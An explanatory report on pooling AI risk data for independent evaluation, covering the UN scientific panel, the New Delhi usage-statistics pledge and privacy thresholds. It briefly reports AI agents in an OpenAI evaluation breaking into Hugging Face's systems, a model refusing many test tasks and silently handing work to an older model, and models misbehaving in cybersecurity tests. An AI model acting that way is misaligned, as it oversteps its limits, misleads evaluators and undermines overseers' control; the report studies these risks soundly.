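# Sharing data for independent evaluation of AI risks, and its effects on power between states

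## What a shared pool of data on AI risks would contain and who would use it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that companies train on very large collections of text, images and computer code. Frontier developers are the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day. They test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release and can observe how people use it afterwards, but they keep most of the resulting records to themselves. A government deciding whether a model is safe enough for its hospitals therefore usually knows much less about it than the developer does, an imbalance that economists call information asymmetry.

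One proposed remedy is a data commons on AI risks, a pool of data that several parties may use under agreed rules. Its purpose is independent evaluation, in which people who neither work for a model's developer nor take direction from it assess the model's abilities, risks or effects.

Who may use such a pool matters to states as well as to scientists, because so few states have frontier developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. It also reports that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of linked chips on which a company trains or runs models) was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Concentration is even greater among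 frontier models, which meet a stricter standard than "notable" ones. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

A host state is one where a frontier developer is based and which can give that developer legal orders. In practice, there are two, the United States and China. All others are non-host states, including wealthy countries such as Germany and Japan as well as poorer ones such as Kenya.

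### How an assessment works

A health ministry in East Africa might want to know whether a model gives dangerous answers more readily in Swahili than in English. Kenya's AI safety institute points out in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that Swahili is an official language of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and that essential services in the region, including health services, use it. Reportedly, one in four chatbot conversations worldwide is about health or wellness.

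The assessors first decide which answers count as dangerous, such as a wrong dose or advice to wait at home with signs of severe malaria. They write matching questions in both languages, put them to the model under identical settings and keep the full answers. Native speakers with medical knowledge then grade each answer against written criteria, which gives a failure rate for each language.

If 2% of the English answers and 4% of the Swahili answers are dangerous, evaluators need about 1,100 questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Someone also has to read all the answers.

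Estimating risk takes more than a failure rate. A rough estimate of harm multiplies four quantities: the number of questions people ask, the share of answers that are dangerous, the share of users who act on those answers, and the damage when they do. Testing supplies only the share of dangerous answers, so the other three have to come from elsewhere. At a rate of 4%, a model that receives 500 Swahili health questions a month gives 20 dangerous answers, and one that receives 500,000 gives 20,000.

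### The kinds of data

**Test results and transcripts.** Developers hold the records of their own tests, and outside testers hold theirs. The public usually sees only a score, but the evidence is in the transcript, the full text of question and answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government evaluators from Singapore, Kenya and seven other jurisdictions. The evaluators put the same requests to two models in ten languages, had a third model grade the answers, and then had people check the grades. In six of the ten languages, the model's grades differed from the people's in more than 5% of cases, and in Japanese they differed in 18.9%. The most common reason was that the grading model failed to flag answers that opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content, an error nobody could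 have found without the transcripts.

Transcripts also expose the opposite error, scoring a model as safer than it is. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and found many answers that were harmless only because they were garbled or incomplete, which an evaluator could mistake for refusals.

Published scores may not measure the behavior in question. OpenAI reported how gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that sorts content according to a safety policy, scored on an exam in 14 languages, but noted that the exam does not directly assess the sorting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with GPT-6 Astra, also acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

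**Usage data** consists of records or statistics of what people do with an AI system, held by the developer or the firm that runs the application. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on difficult requests drawn from real use. Without usage data, an outside assessor has to guess what people ask and how they phrase it, and cannot say how many people encounter a given failure or which model they were using. Some usage data is not collected in any one place, because when a developer publishes its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run a copy on a private machine, and the developer cannot see how it is used.

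**Incident reports.** An incident report is an account of a harm or near miss involving an AI system. Users, hospitals, journalists and developers each hold some. There are two public collections, one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares their policies. Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for, and they can change judgements about risk. In its report on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

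**Training information.** *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a developer already knows before a large training run begins, including the dates, the amount of computation, the make-up of the dataset, the expected abilities, the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. An assessor can check whether the duration, computation and dataset size roughly fit the predicted abilities, and ask why if they do not. Biological sequence data in the dataset may be a sign that the model could help with biological weapons. In the Swahili case, the amount of Swahili text in the dataset would help to show whether bad answers come from a poor grasp of the language or from safety training that covered little besides English.

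Belfield starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised public transparency, except for information that is risky or commercially sensitive. They should still share the more detailed material with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments". A non-host state is not the home government of any frontier developer, so it would have to qualify as a trusted actor in some other way.

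**Access to the model.** Evaluators distinguish three degrees of access. With black-box access, they can ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them examine the weights and the calculations inside the model. Researchers have used this access, for instance, to train detectors of dishonest answers. Only the developer can grant white-box access to a closed model, which is one whose weights the developer keeps private.

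Black-box testing is cheap but harder than it looks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, says the model refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing firm Vals AI. In another test, the system refused about 35% of the tasks and handed work over to an older model midway. The switch was recorded only in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who overlooked the log would have graded the wrong model. Results can also depend on how testers access a model. Anthropic found that its model Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where standing safety instructions precede the user's words, than through the bare programming interface that outside testers commonly use.

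### What makes a pool a commons

*Data Commons*, by Verhulst, Davis and Schroeder, defines a data commons as "a shared pool of data resources" that is governed responsibly, with participation in its management, and available for reuse in the public interest. This definition fits risk data well enough, but the paper's examples, such as Common Corpus and Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, gather material for *building* AI. That is also what most people mean by a data commons for AI.

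A commons of risk data, which helps people judge existing models, should be kept separate from a commons of training data, which helps people build new ones. If test questions leak into the training data, they lose their value because a model can memorise the answers, so testers increasingly keep their question sets private. One organisation can still do both kinds of work. MLCommons, which Verhulst and his co-authors also give as an example, supplied 400 of the test prompts in the joint government exercise.

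A commons also differs from open data, which anybody may download. Its rules can exclude most of the world, provided that several parties can use it on known terms. A regulator's private file is not a commons, because if a company sends its test results to one ministry that doesn't share them, only that ministry is better informed. The likely users of a commons are government testing institutes such as Kenya's and Singapore's, health and other sector authorities, university researchers and auditors. They would also need evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, computing power and expertise to turn data into a judgement. According to the UN panel, most governments, including those of many rich countries, are short of this capacity.

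### Three forms of access

Medical researchers have faced the same choice for longer. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) sorts their data-sharing practices into three forms.

Under open release, anyone can download the data, usually after the owners have removed names and other identifiers. OpenNeuro, a store of brain scans, works this way. Open release is the simplest way to reach many users, but the owners can do little about misuse afterwards. Removing names also protects people less than it used to. In the studies that Hallaj and colleagues review, algorithms could single out individuals from their retinal images with 95 to 99% accuracy, although naming them would require another source of information. A long conversation about someone's symptoms is probably at least as distinctive.

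Under controlled access, a committee decides who may use the data. Applicants state their purpose and, for sensitive material, sign an agreement. UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data, uses this system. Vetting lowers the risk of misuse, but it causes delays and can exclude people without the backing of a trusted institution.

A secure enclave is a protected computing environment where approved users can analyse the data where it is stored but cannot copy it out. This is perhaps the safest form of sharing and also the most expensive, since the host may have to supply the computing power. Users find it hard to combine the data with other sources. Those without experience of enclaves may be excluded in practice, which is a serious drawback for a small ministry in a non-host state.

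A single pool can combine these forms of access. The diabetes project that Hallaj and colleagues work on releases one set of its data publicly, without sex, ethnicity, medication or health records, and shares the complete set only under an agreement. A pool for AI could openly release monthly counts of health questions by language, provide transcripts under controlled access and allow white-box work inside an enclave. This example leaves aside what security and trade secrets would permit.

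### What the ministry can find out today

The ministry already has some results to start from. Azime and colleagues scored models out of 100 on how well they handled safe and unsafe requests. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, averaged 96.7 in the ten African languages and 98.8 in English. Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose weights are public, scored 68.5 in the African languages and 87.5 in English, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Another model graded the responses, but Swahili-speaking reviewers agreed with at least 94% of the verdicts they checked.

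The closest parallel in medicine is *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), which compared models' answers to matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria. On a scale where 2 is a correct answer and -1 a harmful one, small models that a clinic can run on its own machines scored 1.57 in English and -0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answers in either language.

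So the answer to the ministry's question depends heavily on which model people use. The joint government exercise is of limited help. Its two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, but which model had which results was withheld from the published report. The work also dates from about the beginning of 2025, several generations of models ago.

The ministry could run its own test through a public interface. It would need Swahili speakers to write or correct the questions, because machine translation is a poor substitute. Native speakers who checked the prompts for *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic errors of grammar, tense and word choice. The ministry might also struggle to automate the grading. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 as a judge, 71% of its judgements on unsafe African-language prompts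 failed or were blocked, and they stopped using it to save money.

The ministry cannot get the rest of the calculation from its own tests. It does not know how many people in the country ask a chatbot about their health in Swahili, what words they use, or which version of which model answers them. Nor can it see whether the developer has broken down its internal safety results by language, whether Swahili speakers have complained to the company of harmful advice, or how much Swahili was in the training data. The developer of a closed model has these facts or could compile them, but may decline to share them. If clinics run models locally, as they might with the small ones that did worst in Hausa, the records are on the clinics' own machines, and the ministry would have to collect them itself.

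## The United Nations: calls for data commons and a scientific panel that relies on others' data

A ministry that cannot get these facts from a developer might turn to the United Nations. UN bodies have promoted data commons for AI since 2023, and the General Assembly has appointed a scientific panel to assess the technology. So far neither provides the facts the ministry needs, because the data commons in UN documents are mainly meant for building AI, and the panel works from research that others have already done.

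### What the UN has meant by a data commons

The UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of outside experts formed in October 2023, published an interim report that December with five guiding principles. The third called for rules on AI to develop alongside rules on data, and for "the promotion of data commons". The text under it was about public data that could help with problems such as climate change and public health. That description would cover a pool of clinic records for training a diagnostic model, but it does not obviously cover a developer's record of the dangerous answers its model gave in testing.

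The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024. It restated the principle and made two recommendations that in effect apply it, both concerning what goes into a model. The first was a network of UN-affiliated centres that would make "expertise, compute and AI training data" available to those who lack them. The second was a global AI data framework, which a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law would start developing. The framework would set principles for governing training data and standards for recording its origin. It would also encourage ways of exchanging data, such as marketplaces for anonymised data and data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of others.

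The Advisory Body emphasized this because large parts of the world are poor in data, and it linked the failure to reflect their languages and cultures to bias in AI systems. More Swahili text might well make a model's Swahili health advice safer, but the ministry could not learn from a training commons whether the advice had become safer or how many people were getting it.

The same report discusses risk evaluation under other headings. The Advisory Body wanted a scientific panel to help reduce the information gap between companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else, partly by having the companies share information. It also proposed a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, and a regular policy dialogue at which governments could voluntarily share accounts of serious AI incidents. This dialogue is the closest the report comes to a commons of risk data,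 but it would have covered only incidents that strained or exceeded the capacity of state agencies to respond. It would probably have left out harms such as bad advice about malaria given to one patient at a time.

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in the same month. Under its separate objective on data governance, they asked a UN commission on science and technology to convene a working group. On AI, they committed to widening access to open models, open training data and computing power. The Compact calls on social media platforms to give outside researchers access to company data for studying misinformation and hate speech, but it does not call on AI developers to give similar access to their safety tests. The Compact is not a treaty, so even its call on the platforms is not binding.

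The Compact's most concrete contribution to risk evaluation was states' agreement to create the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the panel would report.

### A mandate to read, with no right to ask

The General Assembly set up both bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms.

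No more than two of the panel's 40 members may have the same nationality. The two host states, the United States and China, dominate AI computing power but have only two members each. The other 36 seats give experts from non-host states a large say in what the panel concludes, though not in what developers disclose.

The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI outside the military domain. It may publish an annual report and thematic briefs, update the General Assembly up to twice a year, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. None of these powers entitles it to data from a company or a government. Members can ask a developer for unpublished test results, but the developer can refuse. Even if a developer shared something in confidence, members would have trouble using it in a public synthesis that other scientists are supposed to be able to check.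 Proposals for a global observatory would have a standing body collect data itself.

The Advisory Body had named two precedents, which differ in how they get their evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) synthesises existing research. That works tolerably well for the climate because public agencies and universities collect and publish many of the measurements. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation receives radiation data from member states. The AI panel follows the IPCC's model, but private companies hold much of the evidence about AI.

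The AI panel also works much faster than the IPCC, which takes six or seven years over an assessment and so has time for long rounds of review. The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published a report on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, told reporters that the members wrote it in about a month and a half. A six-year cycle would be too slow for AI, because the models under review would be out of service long before publication. But a synthesis written this quickly relies even more on work that has already been published.

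### What the panel found about missing data

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* went to every government at once, and anybody can read it. This narrows one gap between states, because a small ministry without AI specialists now has the same summary of the published science as the US government. It doesn't narrow the gap in access to unpublished evidence, which the panel describes frankly.

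The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that companies largely design the methods they use to test their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Developers also set the risk thresholds at which they hold a model back, and nobody outside verifies them. Medicines and aircraft undergo standardised, independent assessment, but the panel concludes that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

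The panel's mandate forbids it from making recommendations, but it does describe responses. One is to track how a system behaves after release, using anonymised usage totals, incident reports and users' accounts of what happened to them. The panel found no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy.

The lack of a standard would matter a good deal to the East African ministry. One developer might count a conversation as health-related if any message mentions a symptom, while another counts it only if health is the main topic. Their percentages could then differ by half even if their users behaved identically. The first might also sort its users by country and the second by language. A Kenyan who writes in English would then be identifiable as Kenyan only in the first developer's figures, and the ministry could not reconcile the two sets afterwards.

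The panel's example of privacy-preserving analysis is Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations with its own models. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Very small groups have to be left out because they could identify individuals. Swahili questions about a single disease might form such a group, so a tool like this could leave the ministry without information about them unless the developer ran it separately on Swahili conversations.

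Some of the panel's evidence on chatbot use is limited for the same reason. Its claim that one in four chatbot conversations is about health comes from a paper on health queries to a single general-purpose chatbot. Users of other chatbots, or speakers of other languages, may ask about their health at different rates.

The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Developers' data would help with some of them much more than others. Usage records could show which tasks workers hand over to AI, which would inform the dispute about AI's effect on jobs. Records kept over several years could also show how people's reliance on chatbots changes; the panel complains that it has only snapshots of this. Unpublished safety tests could reduce the uncertainty about whether AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. But developers' data would add little on whether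 AI laws work, or on the mining of minerals for chips.

Ressa was more direct at the launch, where she said that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and "everyone else gets what they choose to share", according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. She suggested giving official statisticians and independent evaluators privacy-preserving access, so that they could measure economic effects that they can now only forecast. This resembles the controlled access and secure enclaves used in medical research. She made the suggestion in answer to a journalist's question, and the panel has not proposed it.

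Her co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, defended the panel's lack of policy recommendations. He argued that making them would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. His argument has merit, but it also means that the panel can document the shortage of data but cannot call on anyone to end it.

### How far the panel depends on developers

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden (2026) criticise the panel for warning against developers' assessments of themselves while basing its own claims about AI's abilities heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

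The criticism applies to some of the evidence more than the rest. The benchmark scores come from Epoch AI, a research group, and Scale AI, a company that sells data to developers. The estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models. None of the three builds frontier models, though their independence is limited because they need developers' permission to test a model before release. Even so, a measurement by METR differs from a company's account of its own product.

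The panel had less evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, traces the panel's passage on the model to three sources. Two are Anthropic's own pages, and the third is an article from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which was taking part in Anthropic's programme. The blogger dismisses all three as marketing, which goes too far because Mozilla was reporting on work with its own software. But the panel could not have tested the model itself and had no right to see the records of those who had tested it.

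The panel's first thematic brief raised the same difficulty in a more serious case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A press release about the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), attributes the breach to the combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents.

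The panel could not require OpenAI to hand over the agents' logs, their instructions or the results of similar tests in which nothing went wrong. An air accident investigator would have had the flight recorder before reaching conclusions this serious. The tests in which nothing went wrong matter most for estimating how often breaches happen. One breach in ten tests calls for a different policy than one in ten thousand, and an outsider who hears only of the breach cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth.

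### The dispute over independence

Governments readily agreed that technology companies should have no undue influence on the panel. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them: Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft.

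A United Nations press release nevertheless describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". For an employee of Google, that can only mean that she does not speak for Google on the panel, which does not make her an independent evaluator of its models. One argument for including company employees is that they know how companies test and what the published accounts leave out. But they presumably owe their employers confidentiality, in which case the panel takes on a conflict of interest without getting the companies' data.

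The UN's existing answer is to require members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Tucker and colleagues reply that, as of July, the panel had published no individual declarations. They note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The panel had also named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with origins in technology wealth) without giving amounts or conditions. None of the three countries is a host state, so the donor list is poor evidence of host-state control, though it may still reflect rich countries' influence. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that none of this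 is evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel.

The complaint became harder to dismiss in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper *Byline Times*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. These ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, and the panel has given strong warnings about both companies. But readers have to trust the members' judgement wherever the evidence is incomplete, which is often the case because developers hold so much of it.

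Independence from governments was more contentious. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had negotiated on behalf of a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

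Tucker and colleagues consider it unclear whether states can filter what the panel publishes, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. According to the UN, the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Bengio gave the wrangling over the IPCC summary as a reason for keeping science and policy apart. Non-host states benefit because the United States and China cannot strike out a sentence about their companies, but they also lose a formal place to insist that the panel seek particular data.

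### One assessment or two

In August 2024, before the panel existed, the argument over independence led researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to propose two separate assessments. The UN would run one, with deep involvement by member states to give it political legitimacy. Independent scientists would lead the other, a yearly assessment of the risks of advanced AI, under a different host. The researchers reasoned that a single process would face competing demands for political legitimacy and scientific independence, and that governments would either slow the science down or ignore a report they had no part in.

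By May 2025, while a UN panel was under negotiation, the Oxford group was trying to combine both functions in one body. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommends that an expert committee draft the annual report and a separate advisory council have the chance to review it. The General Assembly created the expert panel but not the council.

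There are still two assessments, the UN panel's and an international report on the safety of advanced AI that the UK government commissioned. Bengio also chairs the report, and an expert panel drawn from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN oversees it. The roles are nearly the reverse of those that Carnegie and Oxford envisioned, since governments do not review the UN panel's work, but their nominees oversee the international report.

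The two reports are also not entirely separate. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the other report for its statement that safety rests on developers' goodwill. Having two assessments is useful because authors who disagree can correct each other's judgement, but they cannot correct for data that neither group has seen. The reports also share a chair and much of their literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

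### The Geneva Dialogue

The panel's findings went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Bengio complained that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI.

Governments use the Dialogue to exchange practices and look for common ground, and the UN states that the Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement role. Nothing delegates said about data in Geneva could therefore oblige a developer to release data or a host state to require its release. The practical help under discussion at the UN is mostly the older kind, meant to help countries build and use AI. For example, the panel mentions a Global Fund on AI. However, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But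 UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's approach would increase the concentration it is supposed to reduce.

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, where it will consider the panel's next annual report. Member states are due to review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins later that year. In 2024, they called on social media platforms to give researchers access to data. They could use the review to make the same call to AI developers, although it would not be binding.

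## The New Delhi summit of 2026: company usage statistics and a shared repository of safety tools

In February 2026, five months before the Geneva Dialogue, a group of AI developers promised governments some of the data that the UN cannot require them to share. They made the promise at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The companies agreed to publish statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Governments at the summit also launched the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools for checking AI systems. As written, these measures come close to what the East African ministry needs, since it does not know how many people ask chatbots about their health in Swahili and has few means of testing the answers.

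### What the companies promised

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. *The Big Picture* (2026), from the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories: six American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), four Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket) and one Canadian (Cohere). *India AI Summit*, from the Indian think tank CPPR, counts 13 but does not name them. No Chinese developer is on the list of eleven, and TIME reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. So even if every signatory keeps its commitments, the ministry will probably learn nothing from them about the use of Chinese models.

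According to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, the usage pledge covers statistics from anonymised and aggregated data, which companies may share directly or through international collaborations. The statistics are meant to help policymakers and researchers understand how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. Companies have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to meet the pledge.

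The Asia Group expects signatories to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, in which developers describe their own practices. That framework is also voluntary, and at New Delhi governments in the Global Partnership on AI were still discussing how to raise participation, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). A signatory that publishes nothing would therefore break no law, but others could see that it had missed the deadline.

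Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped binding international agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that the official outcome left out dangers people had discussed urgently in the corridors. He is right about the usage pledge, which serves labour economics and which a company could honour in full without publishing anything about dangerous answers. The figures could still help in assessing risk, because any estimate of harm starts from the number of people who ask.

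### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released usage data several times since the summit. Both had started doing so before they signed the pledge, so for them it mostly put an existing practice in writing. The pledge would change more at a company that did not already release usage data regularly.

OpenAI launched its series, called Signals, in the month of the summit. According to its guide to the first version, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month from adults' personal ChatGPT accounts worldwide. Software removes identifying details, and a language model then sorts each message by topic, by whether it concerns work, and by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is just expressing a thought. No researcher reads the messages. The sample excludes business accounts and people who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their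 data, according to the report that launched Signals (OpenAI 2026). People with a sensitive illness may be more likely to opt out, in which case the sample would underrepresent their questions.

The classifying model has a label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care. But in the first version's files, OpenAI merges that label with tutoring, how-to advice and brainstorming into a broad category called "Practical Guidance", so a question about a child's fever and a request for help with homework are counted in the same column.

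The first version had little detail about most countries. Of the 24 sets of statistics OpenAI calculated for it, nine were about India and four about the United States. Other countries appeared only as ranks in a table of messages per person. A rank is of little use to the ministry because it doesn't show how many messages people sent. OpenAI also published a separate report, *How India uses ChatGPT*. India is a huge market but not a host state, so market size may be enough to get a country more attention from a developer.

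In August 2026 OpenAI released its first country-by-country figures on what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by messages per person, but it estimates the share of messages that involve images and other media for only 126 of them, and has complete estimates by age for only 111. The October update of OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 but still leaves out countries with insufficient data.

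OpenAI has also studied usage by language. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* defines a user's primary language as the one in which they send the most messages. A Kenyan nurse who mostly uses ChatGPT to write work emails in English, but asks it about her son's cough in Swahili, would count as an English speaker.

Anthropic's series, the Economic Index, is older and has covered differences between countries since September 2025. Until this year each edition drew on seven days of conversations, but for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) Anthropic sampled some conversations every day, which let it study usage by the hour. It found, for instance, that requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m. and that people ask more medical questions at weekends. Claude classifies the conversations. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had it answer set questions about anonymised transcripts,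 including how complex the task was and whether Claude itself had succeeded at it.

The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. If someone has one ten-message conversation about malaria and ten single-message conversations about topics unrelated to health, health makes up half of that person's messages but only one of their eleven conversations.

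Outsiders can recompute some of these statistics. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the Signals files under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt them with attribution, and Anthropic releases its data on similar terms, along with code. For the September 2025 edition, Anthropic supplied raw counts by place as well as the finished indices, according to the documentation in Baselight's *Anthropic Economic Index*. An economist could combine those counts with different population figures to produce a new ranking of countries. OpenAI's first version contains only rounded shares and ranks, from which nobody can recover the counts.

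Outsiders cannot repeat the sorting of conversations into categories, because they would need the conversations. If a classifier regularly mistakes Swahili questions about medicine for translation requests, the error passes into every table, and recalculating the figures will not expose it. OpenAI has published the instructions it gives its classifier, so outsiders can at least try them on other conversations whose content they know.

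Publication still has value because outsiders can use a company's report to correct press coverage of it, though not to correct the company itself. When Anthropic released its January edition, the *Financial Times* said in a headline that the company was warning of deeper inequality from rich countries' greater use of AI. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a blog post by an outside analyst, compared the headline with the report and found little support for it.

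### Other ways to get usage data

A company could instead share fuller records directly with researchers, perhaps inside a secure enclave. This would suit the ministry best, because its researchers could use the data to answer their own question, such as how many Swahili conversations from Kenya last month mentioned malaria. But the company decides who gets access, except where European law gives approved researchers a right to data. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about some AI companies' existing access schemes for outside researchers, which let a company choose its own evaluators.

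Users can also donate their conversations to researchers. ChatGPT, for example, lets people download their chat history, which they can then share without asking OpenAI. Alternatively, researchers can offer people a free chatbot in return for permission to keep the transcripts. WildChat, a public research collection from 2024, contains about a million conversations gathered this way.

Donation gives researchers the full text, which company statistics never do. If 300 volunteers each gave the ministry ten health questions in Swahili, it would have 3,000 real questions. That is more than enough for the comparison of error rates described earlier, although questions from the same person tend to resemble each other, so they count for somewhat less than 3,000 independent ones. But volunteers are not typical. Someone worried about HIV, for example, may well keep that conversation private. Many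 messages also contain details about relatives who never agreed to share them. Finally, donations cannot show how many people in the country are asking health questions.

The ministry would do best to combine the methods, using donated conversations to learn how people phrase their questions and company figures to learn how many they send. It could sort the donated conversations with OpenAI's published instructions so that both sources used the same categories.

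In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users about their work and, using privacy-preserving methods, linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their conversations. The group was far from representative, and only 12% were women. But the method could measure the share of people who act on the advice they get, which neither testing nor usage statistics can. A health ministry, for example, would want to ask whether people took the dose that the chatbot recommended, but only the developer can link their answers to their conversations.

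### How privacy rules hide small states

To avoid identifying individuals, companies usually set a minimum count, below which they publish nothing about a group.

Suppose a company samples 1,000,000 conversations from around the world and publishes only figures based on at least 200 of them. A country with 0.01% of the use has 100 conversations in the sample, so the company leaves it out of the tables. A country with ten times as much use has 1,000 and gets its own row. But if a fifth of those are in Swahili, and a quarter of the Swahili conversations are about health, the figure that the health ministry wants is based on only 50 conversations, and the company also withholds it.

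The threshold in this example is realistic. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic appears to have compared only countries with at least 200 conversations. OpenAI promises "strict aggregation thresholds" in its launch report but gives no number.

A company can also add random noise to its figures, and differential privacy is the standard way of deciding how much. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular conversation. A procedure M for producing statistics is differentially private if, for any set of possible results S,

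Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, whether or not the conversation is in the data, the published result is nearly as likely to come out the same way. The number ε (epsilon) sets how nearly. At an ε of 0.1, including the conversation can make any result at most about 11% likelier, so a reader learns almost nothing about it. Larger values protect less.

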